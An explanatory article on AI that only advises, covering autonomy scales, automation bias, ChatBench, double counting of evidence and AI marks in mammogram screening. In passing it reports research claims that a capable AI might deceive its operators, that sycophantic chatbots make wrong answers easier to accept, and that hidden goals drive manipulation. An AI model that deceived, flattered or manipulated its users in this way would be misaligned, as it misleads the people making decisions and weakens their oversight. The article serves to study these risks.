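# Accuracy and over-reliance when AI only advises and a person decides

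## Why advice carries different risks from action

Advisory AI gives information, scores or recommendations, while a person makes and carries out the decision. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, a tool that shows a police officer a risk score, and a chatbot that answers whether a headache needs a doctor. AI agents, by contrast, take actions themselves, such as running code, sending messages or moving money.

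People who write about AI risk usually consider AI that only advises safer than AI that acts, and they trace most of the harm from advisory AI to people following its wrong answers. This view depends on an assumption about how people handle advice, which psychologists have been testing since the 1990s.

### Levels of autonomy

An AI system's autonomy level is how far its designers intend it to work without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats this as a design choice, separate from the system's capability. A very strong model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, so an AI that only advises can still be highly capable.

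The best-known scale comes from *Position*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). It has six levels, with examples of the risks each one introduces.

| Level | Who does what | Risks that Morris and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None beyond the existing ones |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts, as with a search engine or grammar checker | Deskilling (for example through over-reliance), disruption of industries |
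| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request, as when it summarises documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Treating the AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person guides or helps | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | The AI works alone | Misalignment, concentration of power |

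In the table of autonomy levels by Morris and colleagues, advisory AI covers the first two levels above zero. Misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, is listed only at the highest level, full autonomy. That placement deserves some caution because the entries are illustrations in a position paper, not based on incident data. Full autonomy also becomes likely only with systems that outperform at least 99% of skilled adults. Autonomy and capability therefore rise together, and the table cannot show which of them causes misalignment. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues connect the danger to capability, because an AI that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them.

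Feng and colleagues define their scale by the user's role instead. As the AI's autonomy rises, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. (Here the "consultant" is a person whom the AI consults, whereas DeepMind uses the word for an AI that a person consults.) An operator plans and makes the judgements, and the AI helps on request. The AI may offer suggestions but carries them out only after the user approves. Feng and colleagues recommend this arrangement for high-stakes work that takes expertise, where an AI's unsupervised mistake would have serious consequences or leave nobody clearly accountable.

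A third proposal, *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), comes from the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It borrows the structure of the car industry's six levels of driving automation. Reavis offers the scheme for discussion and says he is unsure whether it is worth developing. At level 0, the AI informs and people perform every action. He calls the risk there minimal because the AI has no capacity to act, and he would aim controls mainly at output quality and preventing information leaks. His reasoning covers only what the AI can do by itself, and leaves out what a judge or radiologist can do by acting on its output.

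### How a wrong answer becomes a harm

An AI system that only advises can put words, numbers or marks on a screen, but nothing else changes until a person acts. For the system to cause a bad decision, its output must be wrong, or correct but harmful, such as working instructions for making a poison, and a person must then act on it. If the system's job is to raise an alarm, failing to raise one can also count as a wrong output.

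If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *r* is the share of those wrong outputs that people follow, then people make a wrong decision by following the system in *e* × *r* of cases. For example, if 10% of outputs are wrong and people follow 80% of those, this happens in 8% of cases. Reducing either *e* or *r* to zero would prevent all such decisions. Developers can reduce *e* by making the system more accurate or by having it decline to answer when its evidence is weak. Hospitals, courts and other users can reduce *r* through training, screen design or a second opinion.

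Advice gives a person the chance to catch a mistake before acting on it. An agent doesn't, because nobody has to accept its action before it happens. Small errors can also compound over many steps when no user intervenes, as Feng and colleagues point out.

All of this assumes that the person often catches wrong advice, meaning that *r* is well below 1 when the advice is wrong. To catch an error, someone needs time, some knowledge of the subject, and evidence that did not come from the AI. Without these, the difference in risk between advising and acting shrinks. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money on its own with one that needs a user's approval first, and argue that the two carry similar risks if approval is a simple click. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader point that people who favour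 a system's output over contrary evidence lose meaningful control of the system.

The formula *e* × *r* leaves out some of the risks in the DeepMind table. Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after a period of working with AI, can happen even if every piece of advice is correct, and information can leak without any decision by the user. Manipulation raises *r* directly by making the person more willing to accept advice. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, has a similar effect because it makes wrong answers pleasant to agree with. The formula also omits the harm from rejecting good advice, which can be large.

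### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, have wanted even very advanced AI to remain an adviser. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one for the driver to take or ignore. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument.

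According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by using their data to calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out the action. He thought almost any software could run as a tool if its programmers could separate the calculation from the action. He saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because it would have no driving goal, but he allowed that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

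Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has pursued a related idea called "Scientist AI", which his nonprofit LawZero is now developing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a non-agentic alternative to the current direction of AI development. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a system that estimates how probable events are. It learns to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain human writing without taking on the writers' goals. Training rewards it for the explanatory power of its hypotheses and never for what happens after people hear its answers, which removes the incentive to manipulate them. LawZero limits its safety argument to the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that someone builds on top of the predictor,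 or one-off honest mistakes, so a Scientist AI that met every condition could still give a doctor a wrong answer.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied to Karnofsky that tool AIs would not stay tools. He argues that as the AI improves, a firm gains more by removing the person, because the slowest step limits the whole process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what data to gather and what to compute will learn more from the same resources. And an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should at least match the best tool.

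Branwen also doubted the human check. He argued that the more people trust a tool, the less they examine its answers, and that they eventually lose the skill to examine them. His example was "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Human players at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 were losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He also used Karnofsky's example of a route planner against him. The planner only gives advice, but it still changes the traffic because thousands of drivers follow the same directions.

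Events have largely supported his economic point. Morris and colleagues marked autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible, whereas Reavis, writing in January 2026, describes companies whose AI systems execute code, manage infrastructure and conduct financial transactions. Bengio himself told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and fifteen co-authors, 2026) notes that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. By April 2026, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Bengio believed that the same predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. This does not make advisory AI rare, but it does mean that an organisation that limits its AI to advice usually gives up some speed, and what it gets in return depends on how well its people judge the advice.

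### What people do with advice

Researchers define over-reliance as following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, distinguishes these terms from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

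The accuracy of the final decision, which 16 of the 22 experiments measured, is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A person who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without having judged any of the suggestions. The traditional way of scoring over-reliance includes cases where the person would have made the AI's mistake anyway. A newer method, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues, excludes those cases because the advice changed nothing. This makes rates of over-reliance from different experiments hard to compare.

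Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. It produces over-reliance, and psychologists sort the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, where a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic test of both. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

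In the study Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, each student faced 100 events. On six of them the aid gave no alert when it should have, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts (about 41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. Only the figures for missed events have a comparison group, because students without the aid received no instructions from it.

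The students made errors by following the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it was about 82% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, when it was 94% reliable at each. Blind faith therefore does not explain the result very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

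Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. In the article's abstract, Skitka and colleagues report that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this applies to the events where the aid failed. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm the missed events cause.

These participants were undergraduates earning course credit. Aviation Today (2000) describes a related trial with professional pilots, in which airline-style cockpit displays showed a false engine-fire warning during a simulated flight. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

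A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested ways of getting 144 students to check the instructions they received. Some worked in pairs, some were told they must verify every instruction, and half saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time an instruction appeared. None of these measures reliably reduced commission errors, in which students obeyed a wrong instruction. Explaining commission and omission errors to the students in advance cut the average number of wrong instructions obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't change the number of omission errors, in which students missed a problem because no message alerted them to it. It seems easier to get people to doubt a message than to get them to check when no message appears.

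Part of the reason may be workload. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and Skitka's students had to attend to a joystick throughout. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user trusts too much and invites more training as the remedy, when several mechanisms can produce the same mistake. This is a good reason to use the word only to mean that someone followed wrong advice, and to look for the cause separately in each case.

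### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how accuracy and reliance combine. A doctor has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Alone she is right 75% of the time. When an AI advises her, she follows it 95% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one. If the AI is right with probability *a*, her accuracy with its help is:

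0.95*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*) = 0.20 + 0.75*a*

| AI accuracy | Doctor with AI | Errors from wrong advice followed | Errors from right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| 73.3% | 75.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 94.25% | 0.8% | 4.95% |

She breaks even when the AI is about 73% accurate. Below that she would do better without it, and at 60% its advice lowers her accuracy by ten percentage points. At 90% she gains 12.5 points over working alone, but the AI alone would do better still. Complementarity, where a person with AI decides more accurately than either would alone, occurs only when the AI's accuracy is between about 73% and 80%, and the gain over the better of the two is at most 1.25 points.

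The most common kind of error changes as the AI improves. When the AI is 90% accurate, most of the person's mistakes come from following wrong advice. At about 94%, rejecting right advice becomes an equally common cause. At 99%, it accounts for 86% of the person's errors, so a campaign warning staff not to trust the AI would address the smaller problem.

Controls on accepting advice can raise or lower a person's accuracy. If training cuts her rate of following the 90% system's wrong advice from 80% to 50%, and she follows right advice as often as before, her accuracy rises from 87.5% to 90.5%, slightly better than the AI alone. If the training also makes her suspicious of all advice, so that she follows only 80% of the right advice, her accuracy falls to 77%, barely above what she manages unaided.

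The example simplifies in ways that matter. It holds her two rates of following the AI fixed, whereas a real doctor would probably rely more on a system that had served her well. It counts all errors alike, though a missed fracture and an unnecessary plaster cast are not equally bad. It also leaves out overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the doctor and the AI are reading the same blurred image, they may well misdiagnose the same patients, so her agreement with the AI is weaker confirmation than it feels.

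## Test questions answered with a chatbot

To study how people use an AI's advice, an experimenter needs to know what each person would have answered alone, what the AI advised, and which answer was right. Multiple-choice tests make all three easy to record. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test that AI developers use to compare their models. The questions covered mathematics from elementary school to college, basic physics, and moral judgements about short scenarios.

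Chang and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with the help of an unnamed chatbot, for $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. The chatbot was randomly assigned to be either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants went straight to the chatbot, while others answered first, so their answers before and after the advice can be compared. In the table, the "with" columns cover the participants who answered first. For the columns on each model alone, the model received the full question and all the answer options.

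| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 90% | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 73% | 45% | 64% | 64% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 73% |
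| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 78% | 79% | 49% | 74% |

In mathematics and physics, help from GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 12 to 32 percentage points, but they still scored 9 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People with Llama's help did about as well as Llama alone or better. Only on the moral scenarios did people alone clearly beat one of the chatbots. Their accuracy there was 79% alone and 74% with Llama's help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people answered the same question twice, the chatbots' help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong.

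Some of the shortfall arose before the chatbot gave any advice. The website blocked copying and pasting, so participants had to type the question themselves, and many asked a slightly different question or left out a number the chatbot needed. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, given the full question, had answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. A chatbot's error rate, the *e* in the earlier formula, therefore depends partly on what its user types.

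### A model of overlap and trust

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used the ChatBench data to test a mathematical model of when advice helps. In the model, a worker chooses between two equally likely answers, such as yes and no. She and the AI each have some clues. Each clue points towards the right answer on average, but any one may mislead.

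In the model, capability and overlap describe the evidence, while awareness and trust describe how the worker uses it. Capability is the amount of evidence the worker or the AI has, which is the number of clues multiplied by how informative each one is. Kong and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the worker also has. Her awareness of the overlap runs from 0, if she treats everything from the AI as new, to 1, if she sees the overlap correctly. Her trust is 1 if she gives the AI's evidence full weight, and less than 1 if she discounts it.

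Let *h* be the worker's capability and *m* the AI's, with λ for overlap, α for awareness and β for trust. The worker's clues add up to a score *x*, and the AI's clues add up to a score *y*. A positive score favours yes, a negative score favours no, and a larger score means stronger evidence. She answers yes if *ux* + *vy* is above zero, where the weights are:

*u* = (*h* − αλ*m*) / (*h* − α²λ²*m*)

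*v* = β × *h*(1 − αλ) / (*h* − α²λ²*m*)

Her accuracy is then Φ(*s*), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *s* standard deviations above its centre, and

*s* = (*uh* + *vm*) / √(2(*u*²*h* + *v*²*m* + 2*uv*λ*m*))

The last term under the square root is the penalty for overlap. Without help, the worker is right with probability Φ(√(*h*/2)), and the AI alone is right with probability Φ(√(*m*/2)).

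If α and β are both 1, the worker with AI is at least as accurate as either alone, so in this model advice can reduce her accuracy only through how she combines it with her own evidence. Kong and colleagues divide all other cases into three regions, according to who is most accurate. This is the worker with AI in the complementarity region, the worker alone in the impairment region, and the AI alone in the automation region, although there its advice may still help the worker a great deal.

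### Counting the same clue twice

Suppose the worker has 25 equally informative clues, which give her a capability of 1 and an accuracy of 76.0% alone. The AI has five such clues, for a capability of 0.2 and an accuracy of 62.4%. The worker trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, so both weights equal 1 and she simply adds the two scores. The formula becomes:

*s* = (*h* + *m*) / √(2(*h* + (1 + 2λ)*m*))

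With an overlap of 0.2, *s* is 1.2/√2.56 = 0.75, and she is right 77.3% of the time. With an overlap of 0.8, *s* is 1.2/√3.04 = 0.69, and she is right 75.4% of the time, slightly less often than without help. Economists call her mistake correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as independent.

The loss comes from the clues she counts twice. At either overlap, using the AI means she adds up 30 clues' worth of evidence instead of 25. But counting a clue twice doubles its random error, which quadruples what it adds to the variance. At an overlap of 0.2, she counts one clue twice and 28 once, so the variance is 4 + 28 = 32 units. At 0.8, she counts four twice and 22 once, so it is 16 + 22 = 38. Her accuracy depends on the evidence divided by the square root of the variance, which is 25/√25 = 5 when she works alone, 30/√32 = 5.3 with the AI at the lower overlap, and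 30/√38 = 4.9 at the higher one.

She loses accuracy when only some clues are doubled, which is why a more capable AI can make her less accurate. Doubling every clue would only make her more confident in the same answer. The next table applies the formula to the same worker with AIs of different capability.

| AI capability | AI alone | Worker with AI, overlap 0.2 | Worker with AI, overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
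| 0.05 | 56.3% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| 0.2 | 62.4% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.6 | 70.8% | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| 1.2 | 78.1% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

At an overlap of 0.8, replacing the 56% AI with the 62% one lowers the worker's accuracy from 75.8% to 75.4%. An AI with a capability of 0.6 neither helps nor hurts her, and above about 1.16 the AI alone does better than she does with its help. At an overlap of 0.2, any AI helps her, and the AI alone does better than she does only above a capability of about 3.3. An AI can make a worker who trusts it fully and ignores overlap less accurate only if she already has more than half of its clues.

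Even if all of the AI's clues are redundant, this worker never falls more than about 1.3 points below her unaided accuracy. Distrust also helps her. If she gives the 62% AI half weight at an overlap of 0.8, her accuracy returns to 76.0%. Kong and colleagues conclude that someone who doesn't notice overlap may be better off with some distrust, so training shouldn't always aim for full trust.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a more general rule. The benefit of advice equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for using it badly, so advice does harm when the penalty is larger. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor counts a test result twice because they don't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes it into account. The added information can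 also be worth more than the AI's accuracy alone would suggest. With a very rare disease, neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's might justify treatment on its own, but the two together could.

More capable models don't necessarily overlap less with what the worker already knows. If an AI gathers its clues at random from a fixed pool, and the worker already has 40% of the pool, she will on average already know 40% of the AI's clues, however many it gathers. Amin and colleagues infer that a steadily improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps ignoring the overlap. Developers could postpone that point by training the AI on what people tend to miss. Sycophancy has the opposite effect, because a chatbot that repeats its user's opinion adds no evidence.

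Professionals make this mistake too. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring of Purdue University describes the results of an experiment he co-authored, which tested more than 225 radiologists. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than about three-quarters of them, but its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Moehring found that the radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight. They also treated those assessments as independent of their own, although both came from the same image, and so counted the same evidence twice.

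### How participants used the chatbots' answers

The public ChatBench data cover 643 workers. Kong and colleagues analysed those who answered before using the chatbot, comparing their answers before and after its advice. They excluded 685 pairs of answers because the chatbot gave no definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs from 315 people. Accuracy in these remaining pairs rose from 61.2% before the advice to 82.4% after it, a gain of 21 points.

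GPT-4o's advice in these conversations was right 88.4% of the time, while the people it advised gave the right final answer 85.1% of the time. That puts GPT-4o in the automation region. People advised by Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama's own answers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants relied too little on GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues estimate participants' trust at 0.285, which means participants gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of its ideal weight. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they chose GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to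 87.7%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4o would have raised accuracy slightly more, by 3.3 points.

However, under-reliance does not account for all the errors. Kong and colleagues report how often the final answer was right when the advice was wrong, and how often it was wrong when the advice was right. From these counts and the accuracy figures, one can calculate how often both were right and how often both were wrong.

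| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, final answer wrong | 89 of about 1,025 (9%) | 66 of about 818 (8%) |
| Advice wrong, final answer wrong | 84 of about 135 (62%) | 147 of about 221 (67%) |

With GPT-4o, slightly more than half of the wrong final answers came from people who had received the right answer from the chatbot. With Llama, more than two-thirds came after wrong advice, although some of those people would have been wrong anyway or chose a different wrong option. Participants responded to the two chatbots in nearly the same way, even though Llama's advice was wrong almost twice as often. The screen didn't show which chatbot they had, so they could judge it only by its answers. Encouraging people to trust the chatbot more would have helped the GPT-4o group and might have hurt the Llama group. In the same simulation for Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than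 the real participants. Kong and colleagues suggest this happened because people could read the chatbot's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, whereas the rule used only average accuracy and stated confidence.

Low trust also makes the automation region start at a lower AI capability. If a worker ignores an overlap of 0.1 but trusts the AI fully, then under the formula the AI alone does better only when its capability is at least about 5.9 times hers. If her trust is 0.285, that threshold falls to about 1.9 times.

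The estimate of trust deserves some caution because it relies on information that participants did not have. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got a question right in up to 50 separate attempts, but each participant saw only one conversation. Someone who sensibly allowed for the chance that an unfamiliar chatbot was wrong would also look distrustful by this measure. The estimate stays far below 1 but ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the analysis treats questions that the model always or never got right.

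ChatBench is good evidence of under-reliance but a weak test of double counting and of whether overlap makes advice harmful. Two estimation methods gave values of 0.315 and 1, the maximum, for participants' awareness of overlap, though Kong and colleagues could rule out that people ignored overlap completely. Overlap itself was low on their preferred measure, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little to count twice. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in the moral scenarios.

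The model simplifies the task by assuming two equally likely answers, when the test had four options, and by treating a chatbot's explanation as a single number. Kong and colleagues sorted the chatbots into regions by measured accuracy rather than with the formula. Under the formula, their capability estimates (about 0.4 for the participants and 1.64 for Llama) would put Llama well inside the automation region. Yet participants did as well as Llama, so they got more out of its answers than the model predicts.

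Both chatbots also date from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. If people still gave a newer model's advice only a quarter of the ideal weight, they would miss out on a larger gain in accuracy through under-reliance. People may well have learned to trust chatbots more since then, but these data cannot show whether they have.

### Results across many experiments

ChatBench fits a pattern that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found across 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. The paper expresses 370 comparisons from them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

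People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average, but worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.23. The gain may be overestimated, because the authors found signs that studies showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the loss.

The average combines results that differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people with AI scored 0.27 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they scored 0.19 above it. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Advisory AI in medicine, policing and courts mostly supports decisions, so the decision-task figure is the relevant one for those fields.

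It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
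| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If it is right, people would be worst at checking an AI on the tasks where they most need its help. The researchers also point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a person involved who prevents a few very serious errors, even if the AI makes fewer errors overall.

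*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the 2024 analysis shows no overall gain or loss when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and again finds a loss. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only small samples of that work. The combination did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which also leaves less room for double counting.

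The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which any participants were told whether they had been right. The typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback. When participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback, the person and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30, though the margin of error includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. No study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback, and a doctor or a judge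 may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

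## Reading mammograms with AI marks

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts that health services offer women at regular intervals to find cancer early. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Very few of the women have cancer. In southwest Sweden, double reading detects about five cancers and leads to about 19 recalls per 1,000 women. A radiologist soon learns whether a woman she recalled had cancer, but she may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer.

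AI software can mark suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists. In laboratory experiments, wrong suggestions and missing marks made even experienced mammogram readers much less accurate. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI detected more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with almost the same number of false alarms. Unlike the experiments, which measured what happens when the AI is wrong, the trial measured the overall result with the AI making mistakes at its ordinary rate.

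### How the software scores a mammogram

The Swedish trial used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the program in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers, some marked on earlier images where radiologists had overlooked them. The program looks for suspicious calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions in each new examination and gives each region a score of up to 98. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the highest score determines a category from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. Roughly a tenth of examinations fall into each category.

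In the trial, the software displayed marks only on examinations in categories 8 to 10, and only on regions that scored above 42. The radiologist then decided whether to recall the woman.

A region's score is not a probability. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Even in category 10, the Swedish radiologists detected cancer in only about one woman in 14.

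A higher threshold for a warning flags fewer healthy women (false positives) but leaves more cancers unflagged (false negatives). The table shows this trade-off, using Lång and colleagues' counts for the first 39,690 examinations that the software scored in the trial.

| Examinations flagged | Women flagged | Detected cancers flagged | Detected cancers not flagged | Women flagged with no detected cancer |
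|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1.2% | 490 | 136 | 108 | 354 |
| Category 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 36 | 2,667 |
| Categories 8 to 10 | 9,226 | 238 | 6 | 8,988 |

Lowering the threshold from the riskiest 1.2% to the whole of category 10 flags 72 more cancers and adds about 32 false positives for each one. Lowering it further to category 8 flags only 30 more, with about 211 extra false positives for each. The table makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only cancers that the radiologists detected, and they could see the software's scores. It leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

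### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what radiologists do when an AI system suggests the wrong answer. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

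| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

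These figures do not show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, and the two columns compare different mammograms, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of over-reliance. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers leaned towards it more than the other groups did. The experiment also gave readers a reason to trust the system by showing them ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. A wrong category does not always lead to a wrong decision about a patient, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

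In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham studied both kinds of AI error, missed cancers and false marks. They recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy mammograms.

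On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six. These misses are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when the flight simulator gave no alert.

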